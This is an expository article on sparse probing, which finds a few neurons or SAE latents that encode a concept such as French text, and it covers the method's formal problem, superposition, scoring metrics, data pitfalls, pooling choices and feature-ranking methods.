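# Sparse probing: selecting a few interpretable features from neural network activations

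## What sparse probing is and what it is used for

Sparse probing is a technique for finding a few numbers inside a neural network that carry information about a given property of the input. A researcher records what the network computes on inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only a handful of the recorded numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher has a short list of places in the network to inspect one by one, which a classifier that relied on thousands of numbers would not provide.

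Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is an activation. Probes usually read one of two activations. The residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs that the model passes from layer to layer. The feed-forward layers, or MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), read from this sum, process each token separately and add their result back. Leaving out attention and normalisation, one MLP layer computes

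$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h' = h + W_{\text{out}}a + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the MLP activation, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. Each coordinate of $a$ is a neuron. In Pythia 6.9B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, $h$ has 4,096 coordinates and $a$ has 16,384. The model's 32 layers together hold 524,288 neurons.

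A concept is the human-recognisable property that the labels mark, such as whether a text is in French. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations without changing the network. A feature, in the statistical sense, is one of the inputs available to the probe, such as one neuron's activation, but interpretability papers often use "feature" to mean the concept itself.

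### Finding the neurons that mark French

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave sparse probing its name and much of its present form in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Among other things, they looked for neurons that respond to French. They took 28,084 passages in nine languages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and ran each through a Pythia model. They then averaged every neuron's value over the tokens of each passage and trained probes to separate the French passages from the rest. Using probes limited to a single neuron, they found neurons that are active on French tokens and almost inactive on others.

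The team examined the French neuron token by token and found that it also responds to French names in non-French text. Whether this is an error depends on what "French" means, and it can't be determined from the labels.

A dense probe, which can use every coordinate, could have shown that a layer distinguishes French from other languages, but its 16,384 weights would not have identified a particular neuron.

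### The formal problem

Write $x_i \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the features of example $i$, and $y_i$ for its label, $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if not. A k-sparse probe is a solution of

$$\min_{w \in \mathbb{R}^d,\ b \in \mathbb{R}} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $w$. The quantity $w^\top x_i + b$ is the probe's score. The logistic loss inside the sum is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. It equals about 0.69 when the score is zero, and it grows roughly in proportion to the score when the sign is wrong.

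Choosing which $k$ features to use is the hard part of sparse probing. Once they are fixed, the rest is ordinary logistic regression, which a computer solves quickly. One MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and about $7 \times 10^{11}$ triples. At a thousand fits a second, trying all the triples would take about 23 years for one layer and one concept. Starting from the best single neuron and adding to it can miss the best pair, which need not contain that neuron. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Practitioners therefore use quick rankings of the features, or they narrow the candidates with a ranking and then run an exact solver that works for small $k$.

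### Why a few neurons might be enough

A concept may not line up with a few coordinates, and in the residual stream there is little reason to expect it to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard argument that no set of axes is special, using word embeddings as its example. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, produces an identical model with completely different coordinates.

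The MLP activation is different because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2},0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so the layer's computation depends on the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

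Two experiments suggest that the neuron axes matter in real models. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B detected two-word compounds such as "social security" better than the best of a set of random directions in the same space. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the same layers' outputs, which come after $W_{\text{out}}$ and have no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the activations' privileged basis explains the gap.

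### Why they might not be

Superposition works against this alignment. A layer is in superposition when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, where one active concept looks like slight activity of several others.

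Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to store five inputs of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the inputs were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Inputs that are rarely present seldom occur together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers were unsure how far the result applies to real networks.

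A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. If a layer's neurons respond to more concepts than there are neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in the early layers of Pythia. In one layer of Pythia 1B, three neurons each respond to "social security" and to many other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from all other observed token combinations almost perfectly, because each neuron's other triggers are different. A probe that uses all three neurons ($k=3$) therefore does well here, while a probe that uses only one ($k=1$) does badly.

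That pattern does not establish superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that respond only to being alive, being female and playing soccer, respectively. The scores would be poor at $k=1$ and good at $k=3$ without any superposition.

For some concepts, no small $k$ works. The same team looked for neurons that indicate a statement is false, and their probes kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,024, where accuracy on the best layer was 90%. They suspected that this probe had picked up something like the model's response to an unexpected ending, rather than falsehood.

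### Two meanings of "sparse"

In sparse probing, "sparse" means that few of the probe's weights are non-zero. In work on superposition and learned dictionaries, a sparse feature is one that is rarely active across the data. These two properties are independent. For example, a probe that uses a single neuron is as sparse as a probe can be, even if that neuron takes a non-zero value on every token.

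Both meanings of "sparse" apply to probes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which makes them easy to confuse. An SAE is a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and its value measures how strongly it is active. The sparsity of an SAE, usually written L0, is the average number of latents active at a time. In one analysis in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, and limited the probe to eight latents. The probe uses the same eight for the whole task, while the hundred or so active latents change from one input to the next. At a given dictionary size, Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with a higher L0, which are less sparse.

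### Scoring a probe

Suppose a probe for French text classifies 1,000 passages that were not in its training data, 110 of them French. It labels a passage French whenever the passage's score exceeds a threshold. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99 (true positives) | 11 (false negatives) | 110 |
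| Other language | 21 (false positives) | 869 (true negatives) | 890 |

Precision, the share of flagged passages that are French, is 99/120, or 0.825. Recall, the share of French passages that the probe flags, is 99/110, or 0.90. F1 combines the two as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which gives 0.86. Accuracy is 96.8%, but a probe that never flags anything would reach 89% on the same passages, which is why Gurnee and colleagues report F1.

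Looking at precision and recall separately also helps show what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns only.

Unlike these three measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. For a probe with $k=1$ and a positive weight, the AUC is the same as that of the raw neuron, because scaling by a positive weight and shifting do not change the order of the values. AUC also does not depend on how common the concept is, which can make it misleading. If only 1% of passages were French and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed as in the table, precision would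 fall from 0.825 to about 0.28, but the AUC would not change.

### History and present uses

Probing of this kind goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at a late layer. These probes were dense and were used to compare layers. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked individual neurons in translation and language models by the size of their weights in a regularised linear probe. A couple of neurons sufficed for the names of months, while nouns and verbs involved several dozen. Gurnee and colleagues then set an explicit limit, $k$, on the number of neurons a probe could use and varied it for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia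 models. From 2024, researchers applied the same probes to SAE latents. An early example is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which evaluated dictionaries by the best single-latent probe on each of 61 classification tasks.

Sparse probes are now routinely used to score learned dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this with probes of one and five entries on 113 tasks. Sparse probes are also used as detectors. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares them with dense linear probes and with probes that learn which tokens to weigh.

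Sparse probing is also still used for its original purpose, finding which parts of a network to examine. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a search for the neurons behind sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in two Gemma-2 models. A probe on SAE latents was less accurate than one on the raw activations, but its large weights were on a handful of latents, while the raw probe's weights clustered near zero with no outliers. Anyone who wants to intervene on particular neurons may well accept that loss of accuracy.

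### What a successful probe shows

A high score on held-out examples shows that the selected features carry information about the labels in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A small $k$ strengthens this evidence because a probe with, say, three weights has far less capacity to compute the concept from simpler features. A large nonlinear probe might do so, and its high score would then be weak evidence about the network.

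A high score does not show that a neuron responds *only* to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95. Across all the text, however, titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to lower the score much. A short list of features may also be incomplete, because a probe built to use as few features as possible will leave out a neuron that duplicates one it already includes.

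Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a good score may not show that the SAE learned the concept during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose core parts stayed frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on single-latent probing.

A probe shows that a neuron correlates with a feature, but not that the model uses the neuron. To test that, researchers ablate the neuron by replacing its value with zero or its average, then observe how the output changes. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a single French neuron, prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest Pythia model and by only 0.2% in the largest. The evidence that the model uses its German neuron is stronger. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found later neurons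 that continue common German phrases and become active only if the German neuron is active. Some current work on language neurons, such as *CRANE* (2026), no longer defines them by correlation and counts a set of neurons as specific to a language only if disabling it harms the model's performance in that language more than in others.

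## Preparing the labelled examples and the activations

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the labelled concept. The conclusions that can be drawn from a sparse probe therefore depend heavily on choices made before feature selection: which texts to include, which layer and tokens to read, and how to scale and split the data.

### Choosing positives and negatives

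Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians' names, a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will score as well as one that responds only to politicians, because none of the negatives is political. If the negatives are random tokens instead, a neuron that responds to people in general will score nearly as well, because very few random tokens belong to a person's name.

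A researcher can test both rival explanations by including, as negative examples, text about people who are not politicians and political text that names nobody. Gurnee and colleagues built some of their datasets this way. To find neurons for numerators in mathematical formulas, they drew half of the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens. For compounds such as "social security", they collected 2,000 passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different one. A neuron that responds to only one of the two words fails this test. Many polysemantic neurons still passed it almost perfectly, because the dataset did not contain the other inputs that activate them.

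Positive examples also need careful selection. In their datasets about people, Gurnee and colleagues read activations only on surnames, because first names correlate with gender, and included each name at most three times. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each source-code file, because these often contain a licence notice. They took a random stretch from long parliamentary documents, since the opening might reveal the speaker's country.

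Random negatives also contain few examples of rare concepts, so a neuron that responds to several rare concepts can look specific to one. This is how the neuron for arXiv titles could have an F1 above 0.95 when titles explained less than half of its activations. In an invented example, one token in a thousand belongs to a title, 1.2 in a thousand belong to a section heading, and the neuron is active on exactly these tokens. A dataset of 1,250 title tokens and 5,000 random other tokens will contain about six heading tokens, so the neuron's precision on it is 1,250/1,256, or 0.995. Across the whole corpus, its precision is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The two figures differ because the dataset makes titles 200 times as common as they really are but leaves headings at their natural rate.

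A rarer trigger may not appear among the random negatives at all. If it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a sample of 5,000 will miss it 95% of the time, and a researcher would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Guessing which other triggers are likely and sampling them deliberately needs fewer examples. After selection, the researcher can run the neuron over ordinary text and count what activates it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the titles.

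### Choosing the layer

A concept may be easier to read at some layers than at others. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate probes on every layer and reported the best score on held-out data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared layers using dense probes, then used only layer 20 of the model Gemma-2-9B for their main experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16, about halfway through the model, was the best by a slim margin. A layer that works well for dense probes may not work well for sparse ones, because a dense probe can use information spread thinly over thousands of coordinates.

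Reporting the maximum score over layers also overstates performance. If 32 layers all had a true F1 of 0.80, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best measured score would average about 0.84. In practice the inflation is smaller, because every layer processes the same texts and so the errors are correlated. Choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it on separate test data removes this bias.

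### Reducing many tokens to one vector

A text of $S$ tokens gives $S$ activations at each layer, $a_1, \dots, a_S$, but the label often applies to the whole text. Pooling turns the activations into a single vector or score, though each pooling method makes some patterns undetectable.

Last-token pooling keeps only $a_S$. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because, in a language model that processes text from left to right, only the activation at the last token can depend on the entire text. This method misses anything that the model computes at an earlier token and does not carry forward. It also makes the probe sensitive to which token comes last.

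Researchers can change what the last position contains by adding a prompt about the task. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that such prompts made probes significantly more accurate on moderation, question-answering and sentiment tasks. However, a feature that separates the examples only after a prompt may play no part when the model processes the same text without one.

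Mean pooling averages each feature over the tokens. It suits properties that hold throughout a text, such as its language, but the average doesn't show which tokens produced it. A neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French in general would both have higher averages on French passages, so Gurnee and colleagues had to examine individual tokens to tell which they had found. Averaging also nearly erases brief activations. A neuron with a value of 10 on one token and zero on the other 499 has a mean of 0.02.

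Max pooling keeps each feature's largest value anywhere in the text. This preserves brief events but discards how often they happen and whether two features peaked together. If one neuron has the value 5 on the first token and another has the value 5 on the last, the pooled vector is $(5, 5)$, the same as if both had been active on the same token. The maximum also tends to rise with text length, because longer texts offer more chances for a large value. A feature that marks the concept by decreasing can be lost entirely. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so their separate maxima don't either, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that max pooling worked poorly there.

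Attention pooling learns which tokens to weigh. The version that Kantamneni and colleagues used computes the score

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{S} \alpha_t \,(v^\top a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top a_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{S} e^{q^\top a_u}}$$

where training sets two vectors, $q$ and $v$, each as long as the activation. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $v$ reads the concept from it. If $q$ is zero, every token has weight $1/S$ and the method reduces to a linear probe on the mean. If $q$ is large, nearly all the weight can fall on one token. Because the weights sum to one, a text with ten strongly matching tokens may score no higher than a text with one, and evidence on tokens that receive little weight has almost no effect on the score.

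With attention pooling, a probe is usefully sparse only if both $q$ and $v$ are limited to a few features. Limiting only $v$ to $k$ features does not give a complete list of the features the probe uses, because $q$ may still depend on thousands of others.

An attention probe also needs enough positive examples to learn its pooling weights. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), giving the two classes equal influence during training substantially helped an attention probe but did not help linear probes with fixed mean pooling overall. The paper attributes this to training having little effect on the pooling weights when positives are rare. Even with balanced classes, attention pooling did worse than the fixed mean on that task.

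All of these methods except attention pooling, as described here, first pool the features and then apply the probe. The order can also be reversed: the probe scores each token, and the researcher pools the scores. For the mean this makes no difference, since

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t}(w^\top a_t + b) = w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t}a_t\Big) + b.$$

The order of pooling and scoring does matter for the maximum. With weights of 1 on both neurons in the example above, pooling the features first gives a score of 10, while the highest score of any single token is 5. Taking the maximum of the token scores therefore keeps the information about whether the neurons were active together. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) adds an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the highest average over any short window of tokens. The windowed average ignores isolated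 spikes, which helps if they are noise but hurts if they are the signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also mentions exponential moving averages, in which the influence of earlier tokens fades gradually.

The choice of pooling can determine which method looks better in a comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max pooling made SAE probes look much stronger against dense last-token probes, but much of this advantage disappeared when the dense probes could use attention pooling.

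### Putting features on one scale

Many methods rank features by their mean difference, which is the average on positives minus the average on negatives. The mean difference depends on each feature's units. For example, a feature that averages 50 on positives and 48 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group, has a mean difference of 2, even though the two groups overlap almost completely. Another feature averages 0.9 on positives and 0.1 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. It separates the groups far better, but an unscaled ranking puts it second because its mean difference is only 0.8.

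An L1 penalty, which charges a probe for the absolute size of its weights, has a similar bias. A feature whose values are 100 times smaller needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, and it incurs 100 times the penalty. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the training examples.

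Most SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so standardising them can make their rare non-zero values very large. If a latent takes the value $m$ on one example in a thousand and zero otherwise, its standard deviation is about $0.032m$, and its standardised value on that one example is almost 32. A few such examples can dominate the fit. A latent that is never active in the training data has a standard deviation of zero, so the researcher has to drop it.

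### Keeping the test data separate

The final score should come from examples that had no influence on the probe. Researchers often have to choose $k$ or the strength of a penalty first, and they use cross-validation to do it. They divide the training data into parts (folds), hold out one fold at a time, train on the others, and average the scores on the held-out folds.

Feature selection belongs *inside* this loop. A researcher who first picks the best neurons using all the labels, and only then divides the data, has already let the held-out labels influence the probe. With 16,384 neurons and a few dozen texts, some neurons will separate the classes by luck, and they will go on doing so in every fold because the same texts helped to select them. The correct procedure for each fold is:

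1. Compute $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ from the training folds.
2. Rank the features and select $k$ of them, using only the training folds.
3. Fit the weights of the selected features.
4. Apply the same means, standard deviations, features and weights to the held-out fold.

Standardisation uses no labels, so computing it on all the data usually does less harm than selecting features on all the data. But it still passes information from the held-out examples to the probe, and the effect may be substantial when there are few examples or the latents are rarely active. Selection may pick different features in different folds, which is a sign that the final list is unstable. Once the settings are fixed, the researcher repeats selection and fitting on all the training data and scores the resulting probe on the test set.

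The way the data are split can also leak information. Two passages from one document, or two mentions of the same politician, should not fall on opposite sides of a split, because a probe could then succeed by recognising the document or the person. The same applies to synthetic examples and the real ones they are based on.

The choice of validation method depends on how much data there is. With more than 128 training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues set aside 20% for validation. With 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, and with four to 12 they held out two examples at a time. With three or fewer they chose settings by the score on the training examples themselves, which cannot reveal overfitting. In the smallest samples, many methods reached a perfect validation AUC, so their scores could not be used to choose between them.

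Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of their own, since they used test AUC to decide which SAEs and which values of $k$ to carry into later experiments. They defend this on the grounds that they followed trends over many datasets. That defence is reasonable for choosing general settings but would be poor for choosing individual features.

### When the labels or the texts are faulty

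Two of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected had serious defects. One contains texts written by people and texts written by ChatGPT-3.5. A single SAE latent separated them with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they would pick up this difference.

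The SAE made this defect easy to notice, but ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations also revealed it. When the team ran that classifier over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, it gave its highest scores mostly to punctuation.

Text length can be a shortcut too. In three datasets that ask whether a news article belongs to a given topic, one latent reached an AUC of about 0.99, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the articles by length. Its automatically generated description, "sections of text related to mathematical or programming notation and expressions", did not mention length. A simple precaution is to train a classifier on only the length and last character of each text. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the dataset needs fixing before anyone interprets the selected features.

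The other defective dataset is CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, because some of its labels appear to be wrong. A latent with an AUC of 0.76 that appeared to respond to ungrammatical text was strongly active on some sentences that CoLA marks as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Logistic regression also picked out apparent labelling errors, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep". Both methods flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco".

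To check, the team asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The models can also be wrong, so this is only a rough estimate of CoLA's error rate. When CoLA's creators had native speakers make a similar check, the disagreement was 13%. Either figure is high enough to affect how a probe's score should be read.

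When scored against the models' votes, the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. On the disputed sentences, where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. All three had relied on the original labels, but the single latent probably did best because a classifier with one latent is less able to fit individual labelling mistakes.

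### Training with only a few positives

Some concepts are so rare that a researcher has only a handful of positive examples and thousands of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether to use all the negatives or discard most of them to balance the classes. Their study appears under two titles, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

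They probed Gemma-2-9B for spam detection on emails, with 1,750 negatives in the unbalanced condition. They probed Llama-3.3-70B for honesty on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to answer otherwise, with 340 negatives. They kept only the emails that Gemma could classify and the questions that Llama answered correctly without pressure, so that a probe would not fail merely because the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

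Tyagi and Heimersheim compared four families of probe. Linear probes assign a weight to every coordinate of the activation, and SAE probes assign weights to selected latents. Cosine-similarity probes have no trained weights and compare an activation's direction with the average positive and average negative activations. The researchers combined each of these three families with mean, max, last-token and softmax pooling (a weighted average over tokens). Attention probes, the fourth family, brought the total to 13 designs. The researchers repeated the main experiments with ten random shuffles of the data and scored every probe on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

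The table shows how much the unbalanced training set improved on the balanced one, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC for one to ten positives. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
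| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gain in AUC is probably largest with few positives because extra negatives then remove more variance from the measured difference between class means. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ in both classes, the variance of this difference is $\sigma^2(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is $0.67\sigma^2$. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 reduces it to $0.33\sigma^2$, and adding more barely reduces it further. With 100 of each, it is already only $0.02\sigma^2$, so there is less variance to remove.

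Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the training loss of the linear and SAE probes so that both classes had the same total influence, which kept the extra negatives from outweighing the positives. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts about 583 times as much as each negative. They do not report such weighting for attention probes, which had lower AUCs in the unbalanced condition and often achieved high recall after balanced training. This fits the finding in *Relative Representations* that attention pooling performs worse when positives are rare.

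Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made results worse on average, and some of the generated emails were very similar to one another.

SAE probes were an exception and kept improving even at ten and twenty times. But they were hardly sparse, since each selected 1,024 latents by mean difference and then applied an L1 penalty, which may have set some of the weights to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the unscaled ranking can favour latents with large values, but accepted this because they were selecting so many. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger SAE with a lower L0 did worse than the one they used. These results don't show that one to ten positives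 are enough to identify which few latents represent a concept. With a single positive, the mean difference mostly ranks the latents that happen to be active on that email.

These gains are for the probes that did best, and someone with only three positives would not know in advance which those were. Spam is also an easy concept for a current model, and the advantage of extra negatives mostly did not carry over from emails to text messages. A balanced test set also obscures how much false alarms matter when positives are rare. If one message in 10,000 is positive, a probe that flags 1% of negatives raises about 100 false alarms for every real case, even if it misses none.

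## Ranking features one at a time

The quickest way to choose $k$ features is to score each feature separately, sort by score and keep the top $k$. This requires one calculation per feature instead of a search over sets of features. Scores differ in how much compute they need and in the kind of relationship they can detect.

### Mean difference and its standardised form

The cheapest score is the absolute mean difference,

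$$s_j = \left| m_j^{+} - m_j^{-} \right|$$

where $m_j^{+}$ and $m_j^{-}$ are feature $j$'s averages on the positive and negative examples. The absolute value keeps features that mark the concept by decreasing. The computation needs one pass through the data and no training. It assumes that the concept shifts a feature's average and that all the features have comparable units.

The $t$ statistic removes the dependence on units by dividing by the feature's spread:

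$$t_j = \frac{m_j^{+} - m_j^{-}}{v_j\sqrt{1/n_+ + 1/n_-}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the standard deviation within the classes, pooled over both, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Gurnee and colleagues used the F statistic, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them. With two classes, F is the square of $t$. The class sizes are the same for every feature, so both statistics rank features by the standardised difference, $|m_j^{+} - m_j^{-}|/v_j$. The two features compared in the previous section have mean differences of 2 and 0.8 but standardised differences of 0.1 and 2.7, so their order reverses.

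Standardising the features and then taking the mean difference, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does, ranks them in the same order as dividing the mean difference by the within-class standard deviation $v_j$. A feature's overall variance is $v_j^2 + p(1-p)(m_j^{+} - m_j^{-})^2$, where $p$ is the share of positives. Dividing by the overall standard deviation therefore shrinks large scores more than small ones but doesn't change the ranking.

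*Beyond SAEs* instead divides each dictionary entry by its average non-zero value. If an entry is about equally strong whenever it is active, this leaves the difference between how often it is active on positive and negative examples.

Scaling matters most when $k$ is small. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* credits Kantamneni and colleagues with finding that normalising helps below about 32 latents and that the raw difference is good enough above that. Selecting a few large but uninformative latents does much less harm in a probe with a thousand latents than in a probe with three.

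### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(X_j; Y) = \sum_{y} p(y) \int p(x \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\, dx$$

The mutual information between a feature and a label is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when the feature fully determines a label that is positive half the time. Unlike the mean difference, it doesn't require the relationship to take a particular form.

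The densities in the formula are unknown, so Gurnee and colleagues estimated the mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method due to Brian Ross. For each example, the method finds the distance to the $r$-th nearest example with the same label, for some small $r$, and counts the examples of *either* label within that distance. If the feature separates the classes well, almost all of these examples share the label, and the count is close to $r$. If the feature is uninformative and the classes are balanced, the count is about $2r$. The estimate averages a logarithm-like function of these counts. The neighbour searches make this method much slower than comparing means.

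This generality has a drawback when the final probe is linear. Suppose a feature is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often on positive examples and always zero on negative ones. It carries a full bit of information about the label, but its mean difference is zero, and logistic regression gives it a weight of zero. Using it requires a probe that can square the feature.

### Single-feature AUC

Features can also be ranked by AUC, computed directly from each feature's values. A feature that decreases when the concept is present has an AUC below 0.5, so the score is the larger of AUC and $1-\text{AUC}$. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so rescaling has no effect, and heavy-tailed values distort AUC less than they distort means. If a feature is Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, its AUC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\delta$ is the standardised difference and $\Phi$ is the cumulative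 normal distribution, so the two scores rank such features in the same order.

A feature can have a high AUC for a concept even when other inputs activate it more strongly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, using both neurons and transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that approximate what an MLP layer does to its input. Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. But when the researchers examined the text that activated each selected feature most strongly, the transcoder feature was responding to the target phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. A neuron scores well if its activation is higher on the phrase than on the sampled negatives, even if other phrases activate it far more.

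### Weights in a dense probe

The last common score is the absolute size of a feature's weight in a dense probe, which is trained on all the features, usually with an L1 penalty. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons this way. The features must be standardised first, since the size of a weight depends on the scale of its feature.

Unlike the other scores, a feature's weight depends on the other features in the probe. It can therefore reveal a feature that is useful only in combination, but it is less stable. If two features are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. To address this instability, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* fits several regressions and ranks each latent by its median position across them.

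Gurnee and colleagues compared the scores on their Pythia tasks. The table gives the average F1 on held-out data, using the best layer for each model and concept, and the runtime in seconds.

| Ranking | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
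| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Dense-probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |

Mutual information took about 100 times as long to compute as the mean difference and did no better. Dense-probe weights were the worst of the four scores at $k=1$ and the best at $k=8$, as expected, because they take combinations of features into account.

However, to save time, the team had first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. The other scores could only reorder these neurons, so the comparison can't show how many useful neurons the mean difference misses.

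### Refitting on the selected features

A ranking doesn't determine how to combine the selected features, so researchers normally train a new probe on the top $k$. Training sets the sign and size of each feature's weight, as well as the threshold. It also avoids counting the same evidence twice when two selected features overlap.

Refitting is necessary even when the ranking came from a dense probe, because that probe's weights were fitted together over thousands of features. A large positive weight may have offset the contribution of a feature that is no longer in the probe.

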